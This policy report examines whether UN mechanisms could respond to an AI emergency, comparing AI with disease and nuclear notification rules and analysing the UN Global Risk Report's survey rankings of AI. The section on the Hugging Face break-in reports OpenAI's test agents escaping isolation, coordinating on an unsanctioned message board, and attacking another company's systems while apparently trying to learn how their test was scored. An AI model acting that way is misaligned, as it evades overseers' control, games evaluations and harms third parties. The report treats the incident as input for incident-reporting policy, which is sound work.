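In the May draft of the United Nations' *Pact for the Future* (2024), negotiators asked the Secretary-General to write the protocols for emergency platforms and to convene platforms in future shocks. In the July revision they asked him only to write the protocols, though the text still assumed that he would convene platforms later. They also added the principle of "national ownership and consent" and a guarantee that platforms would not interfere with the Security Council. By September, judging from the passage Häring quoted, the text would have required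 governments to consider the protocols after the Secretary-General presented them.

On 5 September Hoffman predicted that governments would agree to some coordination mechanism. Eight days later, the fourth revision of the United Nations' *Pact for the Future* (2024) had dropped the platforms, the protocols and the criteria for starting or ending a platform. The drafts do not record which governments asked for the deletion or why. The new wording addressed several earlier objections by confining the Secretary-General to his existing authority and including two warnings against encroaching on bodies that already respond to emergencies. Critics who objected to overlap with those bodies and to the Secretary-General's discretion therefore probably prevailed, but there is no direct evidence of who persuaded whom.

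### Action 54 compared with the brief

Action 54 of the United Nations' adopted *Pact for the Future* does not include the terms "Emergency Platform" or "emergency platforms". In it, governments recognised the need for a more coherent response to complex global shocks and the UN's central role in that response. Their only request of the Secretary-General was to consider approaches to strengthening the UN system's response, "within existing authorities and in consultation with Member States".

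Governments kept much of Guterres's definition but added a condition. His brief required severe consequences for a significant proportion of the world's population, and the Pact also required them for a significant proportion of countries. A disaster confined to China and India would affect more than a third of humanity but only two countries, so it could meet the brief's definition but not the Pact's.

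Governments left out the list of examples, so Action 54 does not name pandemics, climate disasters, nuclear accidents or AI. This slightly improved AI's position, because the list had named the other dangers but not AI. Governments dealt with AI in the Global Digital Compact, which covers only non-military technology and which they negotiated separately from the response to shocks.

The Secretary-General could still set up another group like the one in 2022, because governments promised to uphold his role in convening member states and working with others in a crisis. But he has no advance mandate that would spare him an argument about whether he should. His coordinating role also became weaker during the drafting. In the July text, governments would uphold his role to "coordinate the whole multilateral system", but in the final text he would only "promote the coordination" of it. This makes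 it easier for organisations with their own governing boards, such as the World Bank, to decline his requests.

In Action 54, governments also stated that "an armed conflict does not by itself constitute a complex global shock", but added that conflict could sometimes affect several sectors. Guterres had not discussed in the brief whether a war could count. However, one of his two examples of a complex global shock was the cost-of-living crisis, and his own crisis group had attributed much of that crisis to the war in Ukraine.

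Under the final wording, the invasion of Ukraine would not count as a complex global shock just because it was an armed conflict. The rise in food and energy prices that followed might count, though governments did not promise that it would. Likewise, the fighting in a nuclear war would be a matter for the Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has nuclear weapons and a veto, but a resulting famine could count as a complex global shock.

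### The missing operating procedures

After the Pact, the UN could recover some of the platform only through its internal rules. Governments did not ask for such rules in Action 54, but Guterres later promised to finish standard operating procedures for global shocks by December 2025. These could settle in advance who would call whom, which staff would be available and who would speak for the UN, but they could not give the Secretary-General powers that governments had declined to grant.

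The UN tracks its progress on the Pact's 363 commitments online. According to *Action 54(a)*, the tracker's entry on complex global shocks, Guterres's executive office is in charge of the work. The UN set up an internal task team, which had a deadline of 30 April 2025. It also completed a short "elements paper", due by 30 June, that mapped existing mechanisms, defined concepts and planned how to involve member states. The executive office was then due to consult governments in the last quarter of 2025. The entry does not mention standard operating procedures or AI.

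The tracker may be out of date, since the United Nations' *Overview of the UN's progress* (2025) gives 25 September 2025 as its last update. As of early December 2026, no public record can be found that the UN finished the procedures, so their contents, including any mention of AI, are unknown.

Guterres could have met his deadline without publishing the new procedures, since his 2023 brief described the platform's protocols as internal documents. But his office had planned to consult governments in the same three months in which it was due to finish, which left little time to act on their objections. If the procedures do exist, keeping them internal would make them less useful in an emergency that began at a private AI company, because its managers would not know whom to contact or what the UN might ask of them.

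## Would an AI emergency set off a UN response, as a pandemic or a nuclear accident does?

No UN procedure would begin automatically just because an AI system had caused a disaster. Governments have agreed who must report a dangerous outbreak or a reactor accident, and how quickly, but an AI disaster would trigger those procedures only if it led to an outbreak or a release of radioactive material, for example if someone used a model to design a pathogen.

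### Disease outbreaks

The International Health Regulations bind almost every country. Governments amended them in June 2024, and the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) reproduces the changes. The World Health Organization (2024) formally notified governments of the amendments on 19 September 2024, and they took effect a year later for most states that had not rejected them.

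Detection starts with national health services. When officials learn of an unusual outbreak, they must answer four questions: whether it seriously affects public health, whether it is unexpected, whether it may spread abroad, and whether it may lead to limits on travel or trade. If at least two answers are yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours of its assessment. Each government must keep a contact office for this purpose and confirm its details every year.

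A government may prefer to stay silent about an outbreak because the news can reduce trade and tourism, so WHO can also act on information from other sources. It must then offer to assess the danger with that government. If the government refuses and the risk is large enough, WHO "should" share what it knows with other states, whereas the text before the amendments said only that it "may".

WHO's Director-General decides whether an outbreak is a public health emergency of international concern, meaning that it endangers other countries and may need a joint response. The Director-General first consults the affected country's government. If they can't agree within 48 hours, the Director-General takes advice from a committee of experts before deciding.

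The amendments added a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency". The Director-General can declare one only for a communicable disease that meets four conditions:

- it has spread widely to and within several countries
- it exceeds what their health systems can cope with
- it is causing substantial social or economic disruption
- it requires rapid, fair and closer international action that involves whole governments and societies

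For the first three, a high risk is enough, so the Director-General doesn't have to wait for hospitals to fill up.

WHO then coordinates the international response, but it cannot send a team into a country uninvited. Its temporary recommendations, on matters such as border checks, do not bind governments and expire after three months unless the Director-General extends them.

### Nuclear accidents

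After the explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government made no public announcement for two days. By then monitors in Sweden had picked up the radiation. Governments adopted a convention on early notification that September, and it entered into force a month later. It now has 136 parties, including WHO and the Food and Agriculture Organization, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*.

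The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the intergovernmental body for nuclear safety and safeguards. Its *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* requires a state to notify "forthwith" the countries that a nuclear accident may physically affect, either directly or through the IAEA. The convention sets no deadline in hours. Its list of covered facilities and activities includes reactors, waste stores and the transport of nuclear fuel, but not nuclear weapons.

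A nuclear accident triggers the duty to notify other countries if radioactive material has crossed a border, or may do so, and could endanger people in another country. Nobody has to declare an emergency first. The government of the country where the accident happened is the first to judge whether these conditions are met, but its neighbours can check with their own instruments.

Under a companion convention, also adopted in September 1986, an affected state may ask other parties for help, and they must promptly say whether they can give it. The IAEA passes on requests and helps coordinate the response, while the requesting state normally directs the work on its own territory.

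### Climate disasters

Weather services and satellites detect most storms, floods and droughts, often before the damage occurs. A government has no general duty to notify the UN of a disaster. It usually asks for help, and under a 1991 General Assembly resolution, international aid requires the affected country's consent.

The UN's Emergency Relief Coordinator then brings together UN agencies and charities. In the largest emergencies, the Coordinator can order a temporary expansion of the whole effort after consulting the heads of the main aid organisations. They consider the scale, urgency and complexity of the crisis and whether local responders can cope. Much of this system grew out of earlier failures. The United Nations traced major reforms to the Indian Ocean tsunami and the Haiti earthquake in its 2023 brief.

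The system works less well for slow damage such as rising seas, because officials have no particular day on which to declare an emergency. Hoffman describes complex global shocks as "sudden catastrophes", which a gradual rise in temperature is not. The effects also differ between countries. One may lose its harvest while another loses a port, and different organisations respond to each. A temperature threshold wouldn't help much, because scientists would need years of measurements to confirm that the long-term average had crossed it, and officials still wouldn't know where to send food.

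Aid agencies have thresholds for famine, based on hunger, malnutrition and deaths. These can trigger help after a drought, but people are already starving by the time a country meets them. It could also be hard to say when some AI dangers began. If officials gradually handed more decisions to AI systems until they could no longer take them back, there might be no single event to report.

### Is there any equivalent for AI?

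As of early December 2026, no UN agreement requires governments or companies to notify other countries of an AI emergency, and no UN official has a specific power to declare one. Guterres acknowledged in his 2023 brief that international arrangements for some possible shocks were "underdeveloped or non-existent", but he did not say which shocks he meant.

The UN's closest arrangement to an emergency response for AI is a voluntary directory of national contacts for cyber incidents, launched in 2024. Officials can use it to find their counterparts in other countries, but they are not required to contact them. The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, but it gives the UN no right to receive those reports.

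| | Disease outbreak | Nuclear accident | Climate disaster | AI emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual first detection | Doctors and health services | Plant operators; radiation monitors abroad | Weather services, satellites | Victims or the developer |
| Duty to notify | Within 24 hours of assessment | "Forthwith" | No general duty | None at the UN |
| Who declares | WHO's Director-General | Nobody needs to | Emergency Relief Coordinator, for the largest crises | Nobody |
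| Criteria | Spread, strain on health systems, disruption, need for joint action | Release that may endanger another country | Scale, urgency, complexity, local capacity | None |
| Who coordinates | WHO | IAEA | Emergency Relief Coordinator | Nobody by prior agreement |

The Secretary-General could still bring people together after an AI disaster if it were a complex global shock under Action 54. The Pact defines such a shock as an event that severely disrupts a significant proportion of countries and of the world's people, affects several sectors, and requires a response from across government and society. No UN body has applied this definition to any of the three incidents below, two real and one invented, so the verdicts are this report's own reading of the text.

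### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The AI agents were supposed to be isolated, but they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

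Hugging Face recognised that it was under attack before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had contained an attack by AI agents and reported it to law enforcement. It did not know whose model was behind the attack. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day, still unaware of its own role. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI made the connection only on 20 July, nine days after the attack began. OpenAI (2026) told the public on 21 July. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI later admitted it could have reacted sooner.

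The incident meets no part of the Pact's definition. The agents reached a limited set of internal data and some credentials, but Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets. OpenAI found that the agents had also used four accounts on other services. This was serious for the companies, but it did not severely disrupt life in any country, and the direct damage stayed within one industry. The two companies and their outside advisers could deal with it. Guterres could have invited them to a meeting, but the UN had little to coordinate.

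A small outbreak of an unknown disease would not be a complex global shock either, but a government might have to report it to WHO within a day, because the health regulations require governments to report events that could become emergencies. Action 54 contains no such duty, so the UN would have had no right to be told about the break-in even if the agents had still been at large.

### The weaknesses in cryptography

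On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies withheld their methods and saw no immediate threat to the public.

The companies knew first and told the US government. The Axios article *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that private discussions had been under way since the summer, involving Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google, as well as the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles US code-breaking and protects government secrets. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels. The US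 agencies issued a public warning on 2 December. There is no public evidence that the UN, or most of its members, knew about it before then.

American officials sounded both alarmed and reassuring. The NSA called recent discoveries by AI firms a "significant threat" to encryption, according to The Korea Herald's *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'* (2026). But the NSA and two other agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" in a joint statement quoted by Matishak and Martin (2026) in *Feds*. Both statements can be true, because a weakness does little harm until someone turns it into a working attack.

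Nobody has reported such an attack, so the discovery has not yet caused the severe disruption that the Pact requires. If someone exploited the weaknesses on a large scale, the damage could reach banks, hospitals and governments in many countries, depending on which systems were vulnerable. A broad response is already needed, because organisations everywhere will have to replace older encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing theirs in the first half of 2027, while Britain's deadline for its highest-priority systems remains the end of 2030.

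The discovery is therefore not a complex global shock, at least for now. The Pact defines a shock by the consequences it has, so its wording is narrower than that of the health and nuclear rules. WHO can declare a pandemic emergency when there is a high risk of disruption, and a state must report a nuclear accident that may affect its neighbours.

Even without a declared shock, Guterres could invite governments and companies to discuss how to speed up the change. He couldn't order them to disclose the weaknesses, though, and there are good reasons not to tell all 193 member states the details. Any of them could use the information for an attack, or lose it to someone who would.

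### Attacks in forty countries

Suppose AI agents disabled payment systems and hospital computers in forty countries, and engineers needed three weeks to restore them. Hospitals are a plausible target. In August 2026, more than 100 companies warned that hospitals and other critical services had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

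Staff in hospitals and banks would notice the failures within minutes. National cybersecurity agencies might realise within hours that the failures were connected, but they could take much longer to find out that AI agents had caused them, or whose agents they were. If the agents ran on a company's servers, that company would probably have the best records, but AI companies might have none if someone had downloaded a model and run it privately.

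The disruption would clearly be severe, since hospitals would have to postpone operations and many people could not buy food. It would affect health and finance directly, and trade soon afterwards. The attacks would also require a response from across society, because governments would need help from banks, hospitals, software companies and suppliers.

Forty countries are about a fifth of the UN's membership, which is probably enough to be a "significant proportion", though the Pact gives no figure. The proportion of people affected depends on which countries the agents hit. The forty largest UN members have about 80 per cent of the world's population, while the forty smallest have about 15 million people, or 0.2 per cent. The attacks would probably count as a complex global shock if they hit several populous countries, but probably not if they hit only small island states, however badly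 those states suffered.

The Secretary-General could then convene governments, companies and UN agencies under his existing authority, as Guterres did during the cost-of-living crisis. WHO could help hospitals that asked, but it couldn't declare a pandemic emergency without a communicable disease. The International Monetary Fund could advise on the financial damage. Neither could run a response covering both hospitals and banks, which is the kind of gap the Emergency Platform was supposed to fill.

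If governments suspected that a state had launched the agents, the Security Council could take up the matter, subject to the veto. If the attacks came during a war, the Secretary-General would also have to argue that the failure of hospitals and payment systems was an emergency separate from the armed conflict.

| Element of the definition | Hugging Face | Cryptography | Forty countries (invented) |
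|---|---|---|---|
| Severe disruption | No | Not so far | Yes |
| Significant proportion of countries | No | Not so far | Probably |
| Significant proportion of people | No | Not so far | Depends on the countries |
| Effects in several sectors | No | Not so far | Yes |
| Need for a broad response | No | Yes, to replace encryption | Yes |
| Likely verdict | Not a shock | Not a shock yet | Probably a shock, if populous countries are affected |

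### Proposals for reporting AI incidents

At a summit in Barbados in November 2026, Guterres called for more openness about serious AI incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants also wanted stronger institutions to respond to AI risks, particularly in poorer countries.

AI scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere made a more detailed proposal at the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Venice in September 2024. National AI safety authorities would agree on incident reporting, warning signs that would require action, and contingency plans. METR has concentrated on what companies should do. The Decoder reported after the Hugging Face incident that METR wants them to log cases in which AI agents misbehave and to examine the worst ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers.

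A reporting duty between states would need a list of notifiable events, a deadline, and a contact office in each country. The list would be difficult to write. Governments might agree to include cases where an AI agent broke into another country's systems, but a near miss in a laboratory would be more contentious, because reporting it could reveal what an unreleased model can do.

A more basic objection is that companies hold most of the facts. A government can't report what it doesn't know, and even OpenAI needed days to recognise its own agents' work. METR's investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and saw more than a thousand records of what the agents had done, but OpenAI decided which dates they could investigate and could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators also acknowledged considering whether their report might discourage other companies from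 inviting outsiders in. They said this had influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their conclusions.

Health and nuclear officials have dealt with a similar problem by requiring the people who have the information to report it to a national authority. Doctors and laboratories report certain diseases, and the government then informs WHO. Nuclear operators report accidents to their regulators. Governments could do the same for AI, first by requiring companies to report incidents domestically, as the EU has done. They would also need powers to inspect records, since a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed.

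Victims can also provide information, as Hugging Face did. An international contact point that accepted reports from victims would not depend entirely on developers, just as WHO does not depend entirely on governments. Victim reports would have been of little use for the cryptographic weaknesses, which had no known victims.

Confidentiality could make companies and governments more willing to report. With some exceptions, WHO does not share a government's notification with other states until the Director-General has declared an emergency. An AI agreement could similarly let officials warn others of a danger and explain how to protect against it, without revealing how to exploit it. Anthropic and OpenAI did roughly this in their joint statement.

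Even with these measures, a few governments would still control most reports, because the leading AI companies are concentrated in the United States and China. In the cryptography case, US officials shared the discovery with Britain before the public warning. They also feared that China might steal the work, according to VandeHei. An agreement requiring Washington to notify Beijing of every such discovery within 24 hours would have little chance of being signed.

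## How does the UN Global Risk Report define and measure the risk from AI?

The UN has no emergency procedure for AI, but it has twice surveyed people who work on risk for its Global Risk Reports, asking them to rate the danger of AI alongside 27 other risks. AI's place in the results depends on their opinions and on how the UN worded the risks and combined the answers.

### How the UN chose the 28 risks

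The Secretary-General's executive office ran the project. According to the first report's methods annex, the UN began by reviewing more than 40 well-known risk reports from governments, companies and civil society. This produced over 100 candidate risks, which the UN sorted into societal, technological, economic, environmental and political categories.

The Pardee Center for International Futures, a research centre at the University of Denver, then defined each candidate risk, reviewed the literature on its causes and effects, and estimated how likely it was to occur by 2050. A risk could stay on the list only if it had a non-negligible probability and would significantly harm both people and ecosystems. The UN did not print the likelihood estimates, so readers can't compare the researchers' estimate for AI with respondents' views.

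More than 20 technical specialists from across the UN reviewed the shortened list. Consultations between December 2023 and February 2024 produced the final 28 risks. Two committees of senior officials, the Deputies Committee and the Executive Committee, endorsed the final list, which governments did not negotiate.

The UN thanked nine of its departments and agencies for helping with the list and definitions. They included the World Health Organization and the Office for Disarmament Affairs, which have long experience of disease and weapons. None of the nine specialises in digital technology, which may help explain why the definition of AI risk is so general. But the UN also consulted the Simon Institute, which had worked on the disaster-risk office's study of extreme hazards, so the project team had access to people who knew the arguments about AI catastrophe.

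The United Nations told respondents that the list was not meant to be comprehensive and let them suggest up to three more risks at the end of the questionnaire. It did not publish their suggestions, so readers cannot tell whether any respondent added "loss of control".

### What counts as harm from AI

The United Nations called the AI entry "Negative Outcomes of AI and Frontier Technologies" and defined it as "adverse effects, whether intentional or unintentional", of progress in AI and related technologies on societies and ecosystems. Its examples were growing inequality, bias, conflicts and misinformation. It did not mention loss of control or human extinction, but it described the effects as "not limited to" its examples, so respondents could take both into account.

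Such a broad definition makes the ratings hard to interpret. Two people might both give AI a 6 out of 7 for severity, one thinking of biased hiring software and the other expecting autonomous weapons to start a war. The UN also left "frontier technologies" undefined, so some respondents may have been thinking of gene editing or quantum computers. The World Economic Forum's survey avoids part of this problem by listing frontier technologies separately from AI.

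Many respondents may never have read the definition, because the online questionnaire showed it only when they hovered over or tapped the risk's name. The UN shortened some names in the published results, where the AI entry became "AI and Frontier Tech". It also changed "Erosion of State Authority" to "State Sovereignty Erosion", which suggests a different problem.

Several other entries cover harm that AI might cause. An attack by AI agents on hospital computers could count as a breakdown in cybersecurity, and a flood of fake videos as disinformation. A few AI companies gaining control over whole economies would fit "Technology-Driven Power Concentration". An engineered pathogen falls under biorisks, which the UN defines to include deliberate outbreaks.

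This overlap does not necessarily lower AI's ratings, since a respondent could give all these risks a 7. It matters more for a separate question, in which respondents chose the five risks that international institutions should prioritize. The UN gave five points to a first choice, four to a second and so on, so people worried about AI could have divided their points among several entries. The report does not include that question's results.

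### The questions and the importance score

The Lloyd's Register Foundation Institute for the Public Understanding of Risk (IPUR) led the survey design and analysed the answers, according to the National University of Singapore's *Global risk vulnerabilities an alarming concern* (2025). The institute is part of the university. These were the main questions in 2024:

| Measure | Question | Possible answers | Risks each person rated |
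|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | How likely is the risk to harm a large portion of humanity by 2050? | 1 (extremely unlikely) to 7 (extremely likely) | All 28 |
| Severity | How severe would the effects be if it occurred by 2050? | 1 (no impact) to 7 (extremely severe) | All 28 |
| Imminence | When will it do significant harm to a large portion of humanity? | Already; in 1–7, 8–15 or 16–25 years; after 2050 | All 28 |
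| Identification | Can multilateral institutions spot it before it becomes a significant threat? | 1 (not at all able) to 7 (very able) | Five, chosen at random |
| Reduction | Can they make it less likely? | 1 to 7, as above | The same five |
| Mitigation | Can they limit the damage and ensure recovery? | 1 to 7, as above | The same five |

Respondents could also answer "don't know" to any of these questions. The UN did not publish how many did so for AI.

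The UN combined likelihood and severity into an importance score but did not give the formula. The scores ranged from 23.4 to 37.2. Adding two ratings of up to 7 could give at most 14, so the UN probably multiplied them, which would make the highest possible score 49. This inference fits IPUR (2025), which describes the most serious vulnerabilities as risks with high impact and high likelihood.

AI scored 31.0 in 2024. If the UN did multiply the ratings, that score could come from an average likelihood of 6.2 and an average severity of 5.0, or the reverse. In the first case, respondents would think harm from AI very likely but only fairly severe, and in the second, less likely but worse. These beliefs call for different policies, but readers can't tell which one respondents held because the UN published only the combined score.

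Small differences between scores also mean little. Weapons of mass destruction scored 31.1, 0.1 more than AI. If the formula is a simple product, about 20 of the 1,111 respondents could have closed that gap by rating AI one point higher for likelihood. The UN printed no margins of error.

The seven-point importance scale also can't separate existential risks from disasters that humanity would survive. A respondent who gives a severe financial crisis a 7 has no higher number left for human extinction.

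### How the wording can move a ranking

The UN did not define the 28 risks in the same way. Some are events, but others are failures of policy, or even objects.

| Risk | What the UN defined | Probable effect on the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Inaction on climate change | A failure by people, governments or organisations to limit climate change and adapt to it | Very high likelihood, because many governments are already doing too little |
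| New pandemic | An event in which a pathogen spreads worldwide, overwhelms health systems and kills many people | High severity but lower likelihood, because milder outbreaks don't count |
| Weapons of mass destruction | A class of objects: nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological weapons, and future weapons of similar power | Unclear, because the weapons already exist and respondents had to guess whether to rate their spread or their use |
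| Negative outcomes of AI | Any adverse effects, from mild to catastrophic | High likelihood but lower severity, if respondents thought mainly of the UN's examples |

Suppose a respondent is almost certain that AI will spread bias and misinformation, thinks governments will probably fail to regulate it well, and sees a small chance that people will lose control of it and die in large numbers. She might rate bias and misinformation 7 for likelihood and 4 for severity, which multiply to a score of 28. If the UN had asked about "inaction on AI", as it did for climate change, she might have answered 6 and 6, for a score of 36. If it had asked about a catastrophic loss of control as an event, as it did for a pandemic, she might have answered 2 and 7, for a score of 14.

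Her beliefs are the same in all three cases, yet her scores differ by more than the full range of the 28 published averages. The UN has published no test of alternative wordings, so it is unclear whether AI's actual rank was too high or too low. But the definitions alone could explain much of the gap between AI and climate change.

### Preparedness and Global Vulnerabilities

The UN calculated a preparedness score by averaging the ratings for identification, reduction and mitigation. These ratings covered only multilateral institutions, such as the UN and international lenders. A low score for AI therefore does not indicate whether a national government or the company that built the system could handle an AI emergency.

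Each person rated preparedness for only five randomly selected risks, so far fewer people contributed to each score. If all 1,111 respondents had finished the survey, about 200 would have rated AI, including roughly 15 of the 83 government officials. Random selection prevents people from rating only the risks they care about, but 15 officials are too few to show what governments in general think.

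A risk that scores high on importance and low on preparedness becomes a Global Vulnerability. The UN gave this label to 11 of the 28 risks, including AI, but published no cut-off. The two scores don't fully explain its choices. Technology-driven power concentration made the list, but the spread of non-state groups such as terrorists and criminals did not, although the two risks tied on importance and respondents thought institutions were less prepared for the non-state groups. The UN presented most of the vulnerabilities in environmental, societal and technological clusters, and may have preferred risks that fitted one of them.

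### Who answered in 2024

The UN invited people through academic and professional networks and gave them personal links to an online survey that took about 25 minutes. The UN received 1,786 responses and removed 675. Of those removed, 511 were less than 53 per cent complete, 144 came from people who had not consented to take part, and the rest were duplicates from the same government or did not fit clearly into one group.

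Of the 1,111 that remained, 436 came from academics and other risk specialists, 387 from civil society organisations, 106 from companies, 86 from UN employees and 83 from governments. The UN found many respondents through bodies with ties to it, such as civil society groups accredited to its Economic and Social Council and companies in its corporate responsibility network. These respondents may be more inclined than most people to favour international solutions.

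Europe and Northern America supplied 46.3 per cent of the responses but have only about 14 per cent of the world's population. Eastern and South-Eastern Asia, which includes China, supplied 8.1 per cent but has nearly 30 per cent of the population. The UN did not describe any weighting to correct for this. It asked respondents about their fields of expertise, including information technology, but did not publish the answers, so the number who knew much about AI is unknown.

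Surveying different people can reveal very different worries. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *What three major risk reports tell us about the world's risk landscape* compares the UN survey with the foundation's own World Risk Poll, which drew on more than 147,000 interviews in 142 countries. Road safety, mental health and severe weather featured prominently in the poll. For the next wave, interviewers spoke to people face to face in 93 countries and territories, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2026 methodology* (2026). This allowed them to include people without internet access. The UN's respondents were better placed to judge international institutions, but less representative of the people a global disaster would affect.

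### What opinions can show about an unprecedented danger

A survey of perceptions can show how worried people who work on risk are, whether their concern differs between regions or changes over time, and whether they trust international institutions to respond. It can't establish how likely an AI catastrophe is.

This limit applies to every risk on the list, but it matters more for AI than for pandemics. Researchers can check opinions about pandemics against centuries of outbreaks, whereas no AI system has yet caused a global catastrophe, so most respondents must rely on what they have read or heard from colleagues. Averaging many answers reduces random errors but not mistakes that most respondents share, so agreement among people who have read the same articles adds little evidence.

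The survey's designers know that people's perception of a risk can differ from the actual danger. IPUR's *Risk Perception Gaps* (2024) is part of a project that uses survey data on ten everyday risks in Singapore, South Korea and China to study how far experts and the public disagree.

The United Nations acknowledged that technical assessments are important, but it argued that perceptions shape policy and suggested that regular surveys could work as a "barometer" of whether institutions were adapting. The barometer argument is fairly strong for the preparedness questions, because someone who works with the UN can judge whether it has the staff and procedures to deal with AI, even if nobody has seen an AI catastrophe. However, the UN's own employees were rating their employer.

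Using perceptions to set priorities can also become circular, because a danger that gets little attention may score low, and officials may then spend less on it. In 2026, the second Global Risk Report warned that environmental risks had become less visible, not less dangerous, and that issues which get less attention often lose funding, according to a UN News story reprinted by allAfrica. The perceived importance of pandemics and other biological risks fell even more sharply that year. The UN linked this fall to the time that had passed since COVID-19 and did not suggest that a new pandemic had become less likely.

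### What changed in the 2026 edition

Xinhua reported that respondents to the second, somewhat larger survey again assessed 28 risks in the same five categories and rated likelihood, severity, timing and preparedness. The UN's public summary does not specify whether the definition of AI risk or the formula for importance changed.

At least two survey questions seem to have changed between 2024 and 2026, including the one about when a risk would strike. In 2024 respondents could say that a risk was "currently occurring" or would strike in one to seven years. The 2026 results instead include the shares who expected a risk within one year and within seven years. If the seven-year figure includes the one-year figure, readers can't compare it directly with the 2024 figure for one to seven years, which left out respondents who said the risk was already occurring.

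The other change concerns funding. In 2026, 86 per cent of respondents said funding for risk reduction was insufficient. There is no comparable figure for 2024, when respondents could choose inadequate funding only as one of up to two main barriers to dealing with a risk.

Small changes in wording can matter when people compare editions. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026 Appendix B* (2026) lists such changes, including the renaming of "Cyber espionage and warfare" to "Cyber insecurity". The UN's web page for its 2026 edition has no such list.

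The respondents may have changed as well. The 2024 survey was anonymous, and the UN has not said how many people took part both times. A rise in concern about AI could mean that the same people became more worried, or that the UN invited more people who were already worried. A change of respondents could more easily explain a move of one or two places in the ranking than a large rise across several regions.

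## How did AI rank against pandemics, climate change and nuclear weapons in 2024 and 2026?

In 2024, respondents to the UN's survey rated AI almost exactly as important as weapons of mass destruction, a little less important than a new pandemic, and clearly less important than inaction on climate change. By 2026, concern about AI had risen sharply and concern about pandemics had fallen. Inaction on climate change still ranked first.

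### The scores in 2024

The table shows how the four risks scored in the first edition of the United Nations report. Importance combines likelihood and severity, and preparedness is the average of the last three columns. The UN had no separate entry for nuclear weapons, so the closest comparison is its broader entry for weapons of mass destruction.

| Risk | Importance | Rank of 28 | Preparedness | Identifying it | Making it less likely | Limiting the damage |
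|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaction on climate change | 37.2 | 1st | 4.8 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 4.4 |
| New pandemic | 32.1 | 12th | 4.2 | 4.3 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 31.1 | 16th | 4.2 | 4.8 | 4.1 | 3.8 |
| Negative outcomes of AI | 31.0 | 17th | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 4.1 |

The ranks exaggerate the differences, because scores in the middle of the list were close. Ten risks, from biorisks in 11th place to the collapse of social cohesion in 20th, were within 1.9 points of one another. With another 1.2 points, AI would have ranked 12th instead of 17th, just above a new pandemic.

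The gap between AI and climate inaction is much wider, at 6.2 points, or nearly half the distance between the highest and lowest scores on the list. But it may reflect only a modest difference in the original answers. The UN probably multiplied likelihood by severity. If so, average ratings of about 5.6 on both questions would give AI's score, and about 6.1 on both would give climate inaction's. That would mean respondents thought both risks were likely and severe.

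The preparedness scores for AI, pandemics and weapons of mass destruction are closer still. Only about 200 people rated each risk, and ratings on a seven-point scale commonly differ from the average by about 1.5 points. Chance could therefore easily produce a gap of 0.1, but would be unlikely to produce the 0.7 gap between AI and climate inaction.

Climate change's advantage over AI came mostly from identification. Respondents thought multilateral institutions were much better at identifying climate risks than AI risks (5.5 to 4.2), but only slightly better at limiting the damage (4.4 to 4.1). The UN attributed high identification scores in general to good global data and to international forums such as those on climate. Of the 28 risks, only space-based events, cybersecurity breakdowns and geoengineering disasters scored lower than AI on identification.

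### Why AI was a Global Vulnerability and weapons of mass destruction were not

The UN labelled AI a Global Vulnerability, meaning an important risk with poor preparation, but did not give weapons of mass destruction that label, even though they scored 0.1 higher on importance. Preparedness must explain the difference, unless the UN also used criteria it did not publish.

Respondents thought institutions were better at limiting harm from AI, which they scored at 4.1, than damage from the use of weapons of mass destruction, which they scored at 3.8. The weapons still had the better overall score because respondents thought institutions were more likely to notice that danger in time. This is plausible, since inspectors have decades of experience in looking for weapons materials, while a company can train an AI model without any international body knowing.

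The UN marked the vulnerabilities by shading part of a chart. The preparedness cutoff seems to have been higher for more important risks. Large-scale pollution, for example, made the list with a preparedness score of 4.6 because its importance score was 36.0. Weapons of mass destruction, with an importance score of 31.1, apparently needed a preparedness score below 4.2 to qualify. Biorisks made the list and large-scale war did not, even though the two tied on preparedness and war scored higher on importance.

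Inaction on climate change is not on the list either, because respondents gave institutions their best preparedness score for it. An official who used the list to set priorities would therefore see AI but miss the risk that respondents considered most important. The label indicates where respondents saw a gap in international arrangements, not that they thought AI was more dangerous than climate change or nuclear war.

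### When respondents expected harm from AI

Survey respondents also estimated when each risk would do significant harm to a large portion of humanity. For AI, 42 per cent chose one to seven years, which the UN's chart labelled 2025 to 2031. This was the largest share for any risk in that period, just ahead of a new pandemic (41 per cent) and a cybersecurity breakdown (38 per cent). For climate inaction, 70 per cent said the harm was already happening. Weapons of mass destruction were not among the top five risks in any period for which the UN published results.

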